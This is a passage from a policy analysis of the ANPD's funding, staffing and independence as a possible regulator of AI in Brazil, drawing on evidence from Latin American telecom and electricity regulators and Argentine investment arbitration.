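Many Latin American regulators get their money from levies on the companies they regulate. In Brazil, telephone operators pay inspection fees into a fund called Fistel, and electricity companies pay a yearly supervision fee to ANEEL, the power regulator. Peruvian law caps such levies at 1 percent of a company's annual revenue.

A levy grows with the industry and spares the agency from competing with schools and hospitals for taxes, but it doesn't guarantee that the agency can spend the money. In 2001 Congress authorised R$518 million for Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, which spent R$225 million. The government froze 24 percent of the agency's budget in 2002 and 38 percent in 2003 to meet fiscal targets. The number of employees in training fell from 480 in 2001 to 180 in 2003. Melo and colleagues found that the freezes hurt Anatel's work, though they saw no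 sign of a significant effect on its political independence.

Anatel's budget has since shrunk in real terms. In 2001 it spent about R$165 million on running costs and investment, excluding salaries. Its comparable budget for 2025 was R$280 million, but consumer prices had roughly quadrupled, so the money bought less than half as much.

The ANPD depends mainly on the federal budget. An AI levy would raise little from a developer with few Brazilian customers. If the levy were 0.1 percent of Brazilian revenue, a company with R$1 billion in such revenue would pay R$1 million, and a developer that gives its model away would pay nothing. Congress could instead charge the banks and other large companies that use AI, but Brazilian firms would then be paying for checks on foreign ones.

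### The ANPD's staff and budget

The ANPD began in 2020 with 36 management posts and borrowed all its employees from other public bodies. Ortunho Junior gives the staff numbers since then.

| Year | Civil servants | Budget (R$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | not given |
| 2022 | 77 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 |
| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 |
| 2026 | not given | 15.6 (proposed) |

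The agency had 218 people in September 2025, including contractors and interns. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of civil servants there doubled while its budget fell by 63 percent, before adjusting for inflation. The 2025 budget figure covers discretionary spending, such as rent, computers and contractors, but not permanent employees' salaries. On the same measure, Anatel's budget was 20 times as large, and ANEEL's, at R$147.7 million, was more than 10 times as large.

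The ANPD calculated that it would need R$24.7 million in 2026 to continue operating and R$39 million to expand. It has since received more money, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), its first annual report since it became a full regulatory agency.

Borrowed employees often leave. Staff turnover was 27.6 percent in 2025, which the ANPD counted as a success because its ceiling was 35 percent. To get a steadier workforce, it got permission in 2024 to hire up to 213 temporary employees for up to five years. It ran the selection in 2025, began calling up candidates that December, and was still doing so in March 2026. If it filled every post and kept all its 2025 civil servants, temporary employees would make up 58 percent of the total, a larger share than at Anatel in 2004.

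Permanent specialists will take longer. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* confirmed a career with 200 specialist posts and put it in the same law as the careers at Anatel and ANEEL, which should help the ANPD compete with them for recruits. In May 2026 the agency asked the government for an entrance exam to fill all 200 posts, according to MLex's *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam* (2026). By July the plan was for 50 posts paying up to R$17,726 a month, according to DOL's *Concurso ANPD terá edital até dezembro com 50 vagas* (2026). Gullino wrote on 1 December, in *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas* (2026), that the agency would publish the exam notice that month and hold the exams in 2027.

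Pay is a problem for technical jobs. In December 2026 the ANPD opened the post of head of security incidents to candidates from private companies. The job pays R$14,420 a month and involves running five units, including the one for digital forensics. In *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*, the journalist Queiroz (2026) compared that pay with a recruitment firm's salary guide. It is slightly less than the guide's figure for a senior analyst, and private information-security managers earn R$22,250 to R$37,250.

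In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year for testing alone, employed more than 100 technical staff, and advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. At R$7 to the pound, the lowest salary is R$455,000 a year, almost twice what the best-paid new ANPD specialist would earn. London costs more to live in than Brasília, but an engineer who can test frontier models may be able to work for either agency, or for a developer that pays more than both.

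For now, the ANPD buys some expertise through the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), to which it has transferred R$5.44 million. Five of the consultants hired this way cost R$82,847 each and study subjects such as AI, digital advertising and the protection of children (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*). Candidates needed a doctorate, but it could be in a different field from the work.

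### More duties than AI

AI is only part of the ANPD's work. Under the ECA Digital, a child-protection law of September 2025, it also supervises how online services check users' ages, let parents control accounts, run games and advertise to children. It began monitoring 37 companies in November 2025, before the law took effect, and later added app stores, operating systems and pornography sites. Some of this work overlaps with AI, since children use chatbots, but specialists who are checking age controls on a games site can't test AI models at the same time.

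The ANPD became much more active in 2026. By the end of July it had opened 24 sanction cases, 6 inspections, 20 monitoring cases and 22 investigations of security incidents, according to *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Palhares, 2026). In one inspection it sent a credit bureau 27 questions about how it explains its use of personal data. Palhares, a lawyer at a firm that advises companies on these rules, complains that some of the agency's demands have no legal basis.

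The ANPD opens sanction cases faster than it closes them. It took an average of 474 days to decide the cases it closed in 2023 and 609 days for those it closed in 2024. In 2025 it closed none and published neither of the two rules it had planned. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* that the agency had 28 sanction cases under analysis in November 2026, 78 percent of all it had ever opened. It closed nine cases in 2023 and 2024 combined. At that pace, the 28 would take about six years, although the temporary staff should shorten that time.

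### Learning from three small companies

The ANPD has also tried to learn about AI by working with companies. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test new products under an agency's supervision. The ANPD set one up with the UNDP and the University of São Paulo, with support from the development bank CAF, and chose three start-ups:

- Metatext, which makes a security tool for AI agents;
- Synapse AI, which is developing a system for managing railways in real time;
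- Prevvine, which has adapted language models for medical use.

The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and dealt mainly with setting up the tests and identifying obstacles. Metatext used synthetic data to reduce the risk to real people, Synapse replaced identifying details with codes, and Prevvine had medical professionals assess its system. The first report found that the companies and the university's AI centre needed to communicate better, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The sandbox runs until December 2026.

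Officials can learn a lot this way about how developers test a product and what records they keep. But the three start-ups volunteered and have good reason to cooperate, so the sandbox gives the ANPD little practice in getting information from a large, reluctant foreign developer. Much of the technical knowledge is also at the university. Lobato reports that the agency's own planned AI centre is meant to provide computing infrastructure and specialist training.

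### What a small testing team would cost

A team of 12 could do useful work. It might have five machine-learning engineers, two security specialists, two engineers to run the computers, a statistician, a lawyer and a director. The rough estimate below assumes that the team tests 20 model versions a year and that the exchange rate is R$5.50 to the dollar. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word.

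| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year (R$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | R$17,726 a month, with the usual extra month and holiday bonus, plus 30 percent for employer's costs | 3.7 |
| Test prompts | 500,000 per version, 3,000 tokens per exchange, $10 per million tokens | 1.7 |
| Automatic grading | A second model, at half the cost of the prompts | 0.8 |
| Agent tests | 2,000 long tasks per version at $10 each | 2.2 |
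| Computing for open-weight models | 16 rented processors running all year at $3 an hour each | 2.3 |
| Outside experts | Doctors, security testers and others | 1.5 |
| Office, security and training | A lump sum | 1.0 |
| Total | | 13.2 |

Paying everyone on the team R$30,000 a month, which is within the private-sector range for security managers, would raise the total cost from R$13.2 million to R$15.7 million. Even without salaries, the team would cost R$9.5 million, or 68 percent of the ANPD's discretionary budget for 2025. The full R$13.2 million would be less than 5 percent of Anatel's.

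The cost of agent tests is the least certain figure. In these tests, a model works on a task for hours and uses far more tokens than it does to answer a question. If each task cost $100, the total would rise to R$33 million. The team could run fewer tests, but might then miss rare failures. Several countries could also share the cost.

If none of 500,000 answers failed, the team could rule out a failure rate above about one in 170,000 for prompts like the ones it used. It could also test safeguards in Portuguese, retest a model after a company announced a fix, and examine open-weight models closely. This money would not get it the weights of a closed model, and 12 people could not cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, medicine and elections equally well.

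### Is the problem money or ability?

R$13 million is a small sum for a country of Brazil's size, yet few such teams exist. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a paper from the auditing organisation Eticas, that the main reason is a lack of demand and funding. They looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. In Britain, by contrast, a government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, which includes auditing and testing.

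Some argue that people learn to audit when someone pays for audits, and that almost nobody with power over AI systems has to pay for one. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5% of that for oversight and governance. They want development banks and other funders to require an independent evaluation of any AI system they pay for.

Their best example is an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits at 40 centres. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to examine it. The auditors interviewed developers and clinicians, reviewed how the system handled patients' data, and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The developer supplied the records, which showed each patient's age and sex, the system's prediction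 and what then happened to the patient.

The system predicted death in hospital for 31.2 percent of men, of whom 17.4 percent died, and for 26.2 percent of women, of whom 12.3 percent died. Its designers chose to overpredict deaths so that it would miss fewer patients. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the warnings were correct for 67.9 percent of the men flagged but only 39.3 percent of the women. The system also missed women of that age disproportionately often. The auditors recommended that hospitals warn staff about this and that the developer recalibrate the system. The figures for younger patients are less certain than the overall ones because they come from one hospital and few people under 40 die there.

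The audit shows that a small team can find a serious fault without seeing a model's weights, if it gets the outcome records. It also supports the argument about money, since the work happened because a bank paid for it. But Eticas sells audits and would gain if funders had to buy them, and its own evidence shows that requiring or paying for an audit may do little good if no one enforces the requirement or publishes the result. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software, yet fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered published one. In 2020, Eticas delivered an audit of a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it.

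Later in the paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity the "binding constraint", meaning that a ministry may have no staff or procedure for acting on an AI system's output or the findings of an audit. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the gap is "not, at root, a capacity problem", unless "capacity" there means only the ability to carry out audits.

The ANPD's record supports part of their case. After Congress gave it new duties and the government let it hire, the agency found temporary staff and opened more cases. The earlier budget cuts were political choices, and Brazil had plenty of engineers throughout. But the agency also struggled to use the money it had. In 2025 it completed 35 percent of its planned purchases by number and 48 percent by value, against a target of 80 percent, though some of the rest were close to completion. It carried out 44 percent of its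 training plan.

Regulators also need years to turn money into skilled staff. The ANPD got permission for its temporary staff in 2024 and expected them to arrive in 2026. Hiring people to test frontier models is likely to take longer, because few people anywhere have tested one for dangerous abilities, and the developers are trying to hire them too.

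## Independence from ministers and companies

An agency with skilled staff and good evidence may still be unable to act. A minister may overrule it, cut its budget or replace its directors, and its own officials may come to favour the company they oversee. Latin American governments passed laws to protect their new telephone and electricity regulators from such influence, and economists have since tried to measure whether that protection improved services.

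### Why governments gave up control over prices

Investors in the 1990s feared that ministers would force tariffs down once the wires were in place. Economists call this the commitment problem, because the government cannot easily bind itself to the prices it promised.

Suppose a cut in electricity tariffs would save customers R$400 million a year for four years, but would also deter new investment and lead to blackouts that cost customers R$300 million a year for the following ten years. At a 5 percent discount rate, the savings are worth about R$1.4 billion and the blackouts cost about R$1.9 billion. A minister who faces an election within four years may still choose the cut because the blackouts would start after the election, while an official with a secure job has less reason to do so.

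A government can do this without seizing anything. *Regulatory Governance in the Latin American Telecommunications Sector* (Gutiérrez, 2002) describes milder methods, such as setting prices below long-run costs or imposing conditions on labour contracts and equipment purchases.

*Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (Wren-Lewis, 2010) models what happens when a government's only reason to keep its promise is its reputation. Companies invest while the government behaves well, but when it takes advantage of them, they stop until trust returns. An independent agency was meant to break this cycle.

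However, even an independent regulator cannot sustain prices that people are unable to pay. Mali privatised its water and electricity company in 2000, with tariffs meant to cover costs and an independent regulator to supervise the contract. According to Wren-Lewis, large price rises proved politically impossible, so the government had to subsidise the company. Politicians then negotiated with it constantly, which undermined the regulator. An attempt to rewrite the contract in 2005 failed, and the foreign operator left soon afterwards.

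A frontier AI developer has few assets in Brazil to lose, so with AI the government is more likely to break its promise to the public. It may announce strict safety rules and then relax them when a developer offers to build a data centre or threatens to delay a product. An independent agency could also make the promise to keep those rules more believable.

### How a regulator comes to serve the company

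Capture means a regulator puts the interests of the companies it oversees ahead of the public's, and it can happen without bribery. If a decision raises the yearly bill of 8 million customers by R$10 each, the company gains R$80 million a year and can afford lawyers, economists and months of meetings. Hardly any customer will spend a day opposing it to save R$10 a year. Officials therefore hear the company's arguments much more often, and some of them may hope to work for the company later.

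Governments can also capture an agency on behalf of a company they own. Gutiérrez repeats the International Telecommunication Union's distinction between three kinds of independence: from the company that runs the service, from interested parties such as large customers, and from the government. When Latin American states still owned the telephone companies, the same ministry often ran the service and regulated it.

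Peru's telecommunications regulator, Osiptel, had private-sector representatives on its board. Mariscal and Kuhlmann report in *Effective Regulation in Latin American Countries* (2009) that some people saw this as a sign of openness and others as a conflict of interest. The representatives occasionally disclosed confidential information.

Rules that protect officials from ministers do little to prevent capture by companies, and a director whom nobody can dismiss may find it easier to favour a company. Brazil therefore bars directors of its regulatory agencies from working in the industry they regulated for the first six months after they leave office. Six months is a short time for someone who has spent years learning how the agency makes decisions.

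### How governments get round the protections

Fixed terms are the best-known protection. If directors' terms end in different years, a new president cannot replace the whole board at once. But the president can appoint allies when seats open, leave seats empty, or press directors to resign. In Peru, people close to the government often got the posts at Osiptel, according to Mariscal and Kuhlmann. In Mexico, the government never removed a telecommunications commissioner, though some resigned. Brazil's government replaced the head of Anatel, its telecommunications agency, in January 2004, before his term ended, after a public dispute about telephone prices.

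Laws usually allow a government to remove an agency's director only for a serious reason, such as misconduct. A government with enough votes can avoid this rule by abolishing the agency or declaring an emergency and sending in an administrator.

An agency with its own revenue does not have to ask a minister for money. *Regulatory Governance and Sector Performance* (Andres, Guasch and Lopez Azumendi, 2008) lists the sources of income of 21 national electricity agencies, 14 of which depended entirely on a levy. But the finance ministry may still limit what an agency spends, as Brazil's did with the telecoms regulator Anatel. Peru's telecoms regulator, Osiptel, also had a levy and faced limits on both the amount and the use of its money.

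If an agency has to publish its reasons, it can less easily hide a favour to a minister or a company. Courts can compare the reasons with the evidence, and journalists can compare them with earlier decisions. But an agency can still negotiate a decision in private and write the reasons afterwards. Mexico's telecommunications regulator, Cofetel, had no procedure for explaining its decisions when Mariscal and Kuhlmann studied it.

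None of these protections helps much if a ministry keeps the final decision. In 2007 Cofetel announced an auction of radio frequencies for mobile services. The communications ministry said Cofetel had no authority to do so and changed the plan. Five months later, after a review, the ministry reissued Cofetel's original version.

Formal independence can be a poor guide to actual independence. In the survey used by Andres and colleagues, Argentina's national electricity agency scored 0.85 out of 1 for autonomy, sixth among 19 countries. Yet in 2002, during an economic collapse, Argentina had converted utility tariffs from dollars to pesos and ended their automatic adjustment, and the agency could not undo either change. Chile came last, with 0.57, although its tariff formula left politicians little to decide.

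### Agencies and telephone lines

Gutiérrez built an index of how well the rules for telecommunications regulators followed expert advice. It covers autonomy, accountability, clear roles, openness to outside participation, and the type of law that created the agency. The average for 22 countries rose from 0.29 in 1986–90 to 0.75 in 1996–97. Over the same period, fixed telephone lines per 100 people rose from 6.2 to 11.4 across 24 countries. He later extended the index to 25 countries from 1980 to 2001 in *Regulatory governance in the Latin American telecommunications sector*.

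Two series rising together is weak evidence that one caused the other, since incomes rose and technology improved in the same years. *Telecommunications Liberalization and Regulatory Governance*, by Gutiérrez and Berg, tried to separate these influences using 57 observations from 19 countries in 1986, 1990 and 1995. It used a simpler index, which was 1 if the regulator was neutral and had enforcement powers, and 0 if not. After allowing for income, population density, mobile phones, democracy and economic freedom, it found that countries with such a regulator had 2.25 more lines per 100 people, a third of the average of about 6.8.

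The estimate is fragile because the index came from the opinions of local analysts and Gutiérrez and Berg left out privatisation. If a country sold its telephone company and created a regulator in the same year, the estimate would attribute the effects of both to the regulator. They acknowledge that their index may reflect serious reform in general. They also cite the economist Scott Wallsten's work on Africa and Latin America between 1984 and 1997. He found fewer telephone lines where a country had only created a regulator, but more where it had combined regulation with privatisation.

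Laws may also matter less than how governments apply them. *The degree of commitment to regulator independence*, a study of 23 countries between 1990 and 2004, combined legal protections with measures of independence in practice, such as how often a regulator's leaders change. A five-year legal term offers little protection if each head of the agency lasts only 18 months. The study found that independence improved the telephone industry's performance and that indices based only on law seemed to understate the effect.

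Trillas and Montoya (2011), in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice in Latin American and Caribbean Countries*, conclude that legal independence shifts the commitment problem without solving it. An investor who once had to trust the government not to cut prices now has to trust it not to dismiss the regulator. That may be an improvement, because a dismissal is more visible than a low price. In *Independent regulators* (2013), using data on regulators' vulnerability up to 2010, they found that independence had a positive but modest effect on the number of connections.

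### Agencies and electricity distributors

Andres and colleagues had much more data: yearly figures from 216 Latin American and Caribbean electricity distributors, running to about 2005, and a survey answered by 43 national, state and provincial regulators. They compared each distributor before and after its country or province created a regulatory agency, while allowing for changes of ownership.

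Their equations use the logarithm of each result, so a coefficient d means a change of e^d − 1. For the average length of power cuts, d was −0.21, which means 19 percent less time without power. Distributors under an agency also had 17 percent fewer interruptions, served 19 percent more homes per employee, and had 32 percent lower running costs per connection. Household tariffs were about 16 percent higher. This fits the idea that agencies resisted pressure to keep prices below cost, but it also means customers paid for some of the improvement.

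The figures for power cuts are weaker evidence because the equations allow for permanent differences between distributors but not for a general improvement over time. Most countries in the region created their agencies in the 1990s, so if better equipment was shortening power cuts everywhere in those years, the figures would wrongly include that improvement in the agencies' effect.

Andres and colleagues also asked whether better agencies produced better results. They rated each agency's autonomy, transparency, accountability and tools on a scale from 0 to 1, and report that power cuts were about 8 percent fewer and shorter where the rating was one standard deviation higher. That standard deviation was 0.343, but among the agencies themselves it was only 0.105. The larger number seems to include zeros for the years before an agency existed, so much of the result repeats the comparison between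 having an agency and having none. For a difference of 0.105, their coefficient implies power cuts about 3 percent shorter.

The study rated each agency only once and assumed that its quality had never changed. The agencies also filled in the survey about themselves. An agency is more likely to flatter itself about its habits than about the text of a law, which may be why measures of everyday practice explained less than measures of the written rules.

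### Corruption and excess staff

A corrupt official may tolerate a wasteful company in return for money or jobs for friends. Wren-Lewis tested this with data on 153 electricity distributors in 18 countries from 1995 to 2007. He estimated how many employees each distributor needed, given its number of customers and the power it sold, then looked at which factors were associated with having more. His measure of corruption came from experts who rate countries for investors.

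For a state-owned distributor with no independent agency, a one-standard-deviation increase in corruption was associated with 19 percent more employees. With an independent agency, it was associated with about 6 percent more. Private ownership also weakened the link between corruption and employee numbers, by about 40 percent.

The quality of the agency also mattered. At an average level of corruption, distributors under the worst-rated 30 percent of agencies had about 12 percent more employees than distributors with no agency, and those under the other 70 percent had about 11 percent fewer. A badly designed agency may therefore be worse than none. Wren-Lewis chose the 30 percent cut-off because it gave the widest gap, which exaggerates the difference, but he still found a clear gap with other cut-offs.

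He also found that distributors became less efficient as their agency aged. By contrast, Andres and colleagues had found that power cuts fell by about 9 percent for each year of an agency's experience, though the decline slowed over time. The two studies measured different things, and neither settles whether agencies improve with experience or slowly get worse.

### Contracts that change after the auction

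Companies, like governments, can break bargains. A company may win a concession by promising low prices or heavy investment, then ask for easier terms once it is hard for the state to replace. In a 2004 book, José Luis Guasch counted such renegotiations among about 1,000 Latin American concessions. Companies and governments had renegotiated 61 percent of the contracts signed where no regulator existed, but 17 percent of those signed where one did.

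Much of that gap may come from differences between industries. Telephone and electricity companies usually had a regulator and rarely renegotiated, while water companies often had none and renegotiated frequently. Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub therefore looked only at water and transport, using some 300 concessions that five countries awarded between 1989 and 2000. They still found that companies were less likely to obtain a renegotiation if a regulator was in place when the government awarded the contract.

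In later work that Wren-Lewis summarises, Guasch and Straub found that corruption made renegotiations started by companies more common and those started by governments less common. Having a regulator from the beginning reduced the effect on renegotiations started by companies.

AI developers don't hold concessions, but they make promises to regulators, as Meta did to get the ANPD's suspension lifted. Such a company could later ask for easier terms, once many more people depend on its product.

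### Countries that build good agencies differ in other ways

All these studies are hard to interpret because a country with honest courts, competent ministries and a stable currency is more likely to create a good agency, and its power company would probably improve even without one.

Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences, such as mountains or a long legal tradition, but not of other changes that happened around the time the agency was created. Many governments created their agencies in the same few years that they ended high inflation, opened their markets and sold state companies.

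Researchers can control for some of these changes. When Wren-Lewis controlled for income per person, wages, urbanisation and other national characteristics, the gap between good and bad agencies remained. But nobody has a measure of everything that makes a government competent.

Another method is to use an instrument, something that influences the quality of the agency but has no other connection to the result. Wren-Lewis used the quality of telecommunications and water regulation. A government that improves telephone regulation will often improve electricity regulation too, but a telephone regulator has no say in how many people a power company employs. The gap between good and bad electricity agencies remained, though he could measure it less precisely. This method addresses the possibility that an efficient power company led to a better agency. It works less well if a capable government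 improved all its industries by many different means.

Gutiérrez and Berg used a weaker instrument. They multiplied each country's estimated likelihood of having a good regulator by whether it actually had one, which reintroduced the problem the instrument was meant to solve. Trillas and Montoya describe their own instruments as "far from perfect".

The studies' estimates of the effect differ more in size than in direction. A good agency probably helps, and a modest benefit is more plausible than the largest estimates.

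Chile's telecommunications office, Subtel, shows that a regulator can work as part of a ministry. On Gutiérrez's measures of a regulator's design, Chile and Mexico each scored 0.5 and Peru scored the maximum of 1. But Mariscal and Kuhlmann found that, of the three, Chile had the most telephones per person and the most competition among mobile operators. In Peru, one company still had 61 percent of the mobile market and more than 90 percent of internet subscribers. Peru is much poorer, which explains some of its low telephone use, but not necessarily its lack of competition.

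Mariscal and Kuhlmann attribute Chile's success to clear responsibilities and open procedures. After 2000, companies took part in decisions and could take disputes to a three-member commission, and the time to put a new rule into effect fell from more than a year to seven months. Three countries are too few to show that autonomy doesn't matter. Chile may also have had less need for a separate agency because its ministries rarely interfered.

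### Argentina, Mexico and Brazil take back control

Argentina's electricity and gas regulators, ENRE and Enargas, were meant to have boards with fixed terms. In 2007 the government replaced the Enargas board with an administrator who answered to the government, and such administrators ran the agency for years. New boards followed, but in 2020 President Alberto Fernández's government appointed administrators to both agencies while it froze tariffs. His successor, Javier Milei, declared an energy emergency in December 2023 and took control of both again, this time to raise tariffs. A 2024 law provided for merging the two.

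Fernández and Milei had opposite aims for prices but used the same method to achieve them. An investor pleased with Milei's tariffs would still have reason to worry that the next president could change them the same way.

In 2013 Mexico replaced Cofetel, its telecommunications regulator, with an institute whose autonomy the constitution guaranteed, the strongest protection a country can offer. In December 2024 the governing coalition, which had the votes to amend the constitution, abolished the institute and other autonomous bodies. It also ended the independence of the two energy regulators, whose work passed to the energy ministry and a commission under it. The government said these agencies were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries.

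A 2025 law made a new commission, the CRT, responsible for regulating telecommunications and placed it under a government digital agency. The CRT must regulate a market in which CFE, the state electricity company, also competes. Access Partnership, a consultancy, expects this to test the CRT's impartiality.

Brazil's regulatory agencies have survived, but governments have often left them short of money and directors. ANEEL, the electricity regulator, had only four directors for part of 2024 because one seat was empty, and their votes sometimes tied. In mid-2025 a spending freeze cut its budget by about a quarter, and the agency dismissed contract workers and shortened its opening hours. The fuel regulator suspended its checks on petrol quality for a month.

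Congress approved extra credits in November 2026, with less than two months of the budget year left. An agency can use late funding to pay overdue bills, but it cannot recover the inspections it cancelled in July. Companies that escape inspection benefit from a spending freeze even if the government imposes it only to meet a fiscal target.

### How independent is the ANPD?

The ANPD began as part of the presidency. The 2019 law that created it gave it technical autonomy, but the presidency supplied its budget and posts. This was awkward for an agency that also had to supervise how the federal government used personal data. The law described the arrangement as temporary.

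In 2022 the ANPD became a public authority with its own legal identity, and in 2023 the government attached it to the justice ministry. On 17 September 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva turned it into a regulatory agency by provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it within about four months, not counting recess. Congress approved the measure, which became Law 15.352 in February 2026.

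The new status put the ANPD under the same general law as Anatel and ANEEL. Under that law, agencies are not subordinate to a ministry and must follow rules for consulting the public and explaining their decisions. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the ANPD's directors had served fixed terms from the beginning.

| Protection | The ANPD's position | How a government could still weaken it |
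|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Five directors, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Nominate allies or leave seats empty |
| Removal only for cause | Directors lose their posts only by resignation, final conviction in court or disciplinary proceedings | Press them to resign, or reorganise the agency by law |
| Own revenue | No levy on companies; its fines go to a separate public fund | Freeze or cut its budget |
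| Published reasons | Must give reasons for decisions, consult on new rules and report every year | Settle the matter privately and write the reasons later |
| Secure powers | Data protection powers come from a law; the powers added in May 2026 come from decrees | Revoke the decrees without asking Congress |

The ANPD's most serious weakness is that it has no revenue of its own. Its budget shrank after 2022 while Congress and the government gave it more to do, and this did not require dismissing a director.

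The ANPD's AI powers are also insecure. A president who disliked how it used the May 2026 decrees could repeal them without Congress. Removing powers written into a law would take a vote in Congress, or another provisional measure that Congress would have to approve.

The agency's record is better than these weaknesses suggest. Its first president, Waldemar Ortunho Junior, took the job in 2020 under President Jair Bolsonaro. His fixed term held through a change of government, and he stayed until November 2026, nearly four years after Bolsonaro's opponent, Lula, took office. In 2024 the agency also sanctioned INSS, the federal social security institute, for failing to tell people about a data breach. INSS only had to publicise the violation, and the data protection law does not allow fines against public bodies.

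The ANPD's cases against Meta and Grok are weaker evidence of its independence from ministers. Meta and Grok's developer, xAI, are foreign companies with few allies in the government, and the justice ministry's own consumer office joined the action over Grok. A harder test would be an order against an AI system that a ministry had bought, or against a developer about to announce a large investment. The government is seeking such investment, and Lula signed tax breaks for data centres on the same day he made the ANPD a regulatory agency.

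Capture by companies is a separate risk. It may grow as the ANPD does more work on AI, because the agency's temporary specialists may seek their next job at an AI developer. The ANPD could at least disclose its meetings with companies and keep officials off cases that involve a former employer.

### Who elected the regulator?

Voters cannot remove the directors of an independent agency. If the directors set prices too high or block a useful product, voters can punish only politicians, who say the decision was not theirs. Gutiérrez quotes a view that independence on the American model is an "abdication of the political responsibility of elected officials".

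Presidents have often made the same complaint. *Behavioral Regulatory Agencies* (Trillas, 2016) opens with a remark from 1963 by the French president Charles de Gaulle. He mocked committees' opinions, gave the committees comic names, and said that what counted was what the French people wanted, which he believed he had understood for almost 25 years. In 2003 Lula, newly elected to his first term as president of Brazil, complained that the country's agencies were making decisions that belonged to the government. His predecessor had chosen the directors who were raising telephone and electricity prices.

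Defenders of independent regulators usually reply that elected politicians still make the important choices. Congress writes the law, the Senate confirms the directors, and courts can overturn what they do. The agency applies the law to particular companies, which is where a minister's involvement is most likely to become a favour or a punishment. A government that dislikes the results can change the law in public. Andres and colleagues treat accountability to Congress and openness to the public as parts of good regulation, alongside autonomy.

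This reply is stronger for electricity than for AI. A tariff law can contain a formula, so the directors mostly argue about the numbers that go into it. There is no formula for how much risk of a cyberattack to accept in return for a more useful model, or for whether a chatbot should discuss suicide with a 16-year-old. If Congress tells an agency only to prevent "serious harm", unelected directors will decide questions the public disagrees on.

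Trillas, in *Independent Regulators*, accepts that independence has costs as well as benefits, and the costs depend on how much the law leaves the regulator to decide. Congress could list the harms it wants to prevent and the kinds of model it wants checked, and review the list every two years. The ANPD would then decide whether a company had met the standard and publish its reasons. A minister could argue in Congress for a different standard but could not exempt a single company from the existing one.

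## Trade and investment pressure from abroad

Pressure from abroad may make a regulator hesitate even when its own government does not interfere. A foreign company can seek compensation from an arbitration tribunal, its home government can impose tariffs on the country's exports, and a trade agreement may bar the regulator from requesting certain information. Tribunals and tariffs leave the regulator's order in force but add costs, which usually fall on taxpayers or exporters.

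### Argentina's dollar tariffs

When Argentina privatised its gas and electricity networks in the early 1990s, the law fixed the peso at one US dollar. Foreign buyers worried that this would not last, so the government let the companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and convert them into pesos when they billed customers. This meant that customers would bear the loss if the peso fell. Gas pipeline companies could also raise their tariffs every six months in line with American producer prices.

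The formula became hard to defend once Argentina was in recession, because it kept raising gas tariffs while other Argentine prices were falling. The gas companies agreed to postpone one increase in January 2000, and a court later suspended the adjustments. In January 2002, during a financial collapse, Congress ended the peso's link to the dollar, converted utility tariffs into pesos at the old rate of one to one, and banned indexing to foreign prices. By mid-2002, a dollar cost more than 3.5 pesos. A pipeline company that used to collect 10 dollars for a shipment now collected 10 pesos, worth less than 3 dollars, but still owed its foreign lenders dollars.

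Foreign investors brought more than 40 arbitration claims over the crisis. Most relied on bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly. These treaties usually let an investor take the host state to a panel of three arbitrators without needing its own government to bring the case.

One claimant was CMS, a Michigan energy company that owned 29 percent of a gas pipeline company in northern Argentina. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal awarded it $133.2 million plus interest. The tribunal found no expropriation, since CMS still owned its shares and the pipeline company still ran its business. But the treaty also required "fair and equitable treatment", and the tribunal held that Argentina had breached that requirement by dismantling the tariff rules that had persuaded CMS to invest. It set the compensation by estimating how much the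 new rules had reduced the value of the shares.

Argentina argued that the emergency had left it no choice. International law accepts this defence of necessity only if the measure was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if the state did not contribute substantially to the danger. The tribunal decided that the crisis was severe but short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that its own policies had helped cause the crisis. In 2007 a review committee found serious legal errors in this reasoning, but it could not retry the case and left the compensation in place.

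A different tribunal accepted much of the same defence. LG&E, a Kentucky company with shares in three Argentine gas distributors, sued under the same treaty over the same law. In 2006 its tribunal ruled that Argentina had broken the treaty but owed nothing for losses between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003, when unemployment, poverty and political disorder threatened the state. It awarded the investors $57.4 million for losses outside that period. The Brazilian jurist Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals. An official who read the treaty in January 2002 could not have predicted how a tribunal would rule on Argentina's defence.

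Argentina delayed payment for years. In 2012 the United States withdrew trade preferences from some Argentine exports because of unpaid awards, including the one to CMS. Argentina settled that award and four others in 2013, mostly with government bonds.

### Could an AI developer bring such a claim?

No American or Chinese developer could bring an arbitration claim against Brazil under an investment treaty. Brazil signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s, but its Congress ratified none of them, and its newer agreements allow arbitration only between the two governments. A developer could still sue in a Brazilian court.

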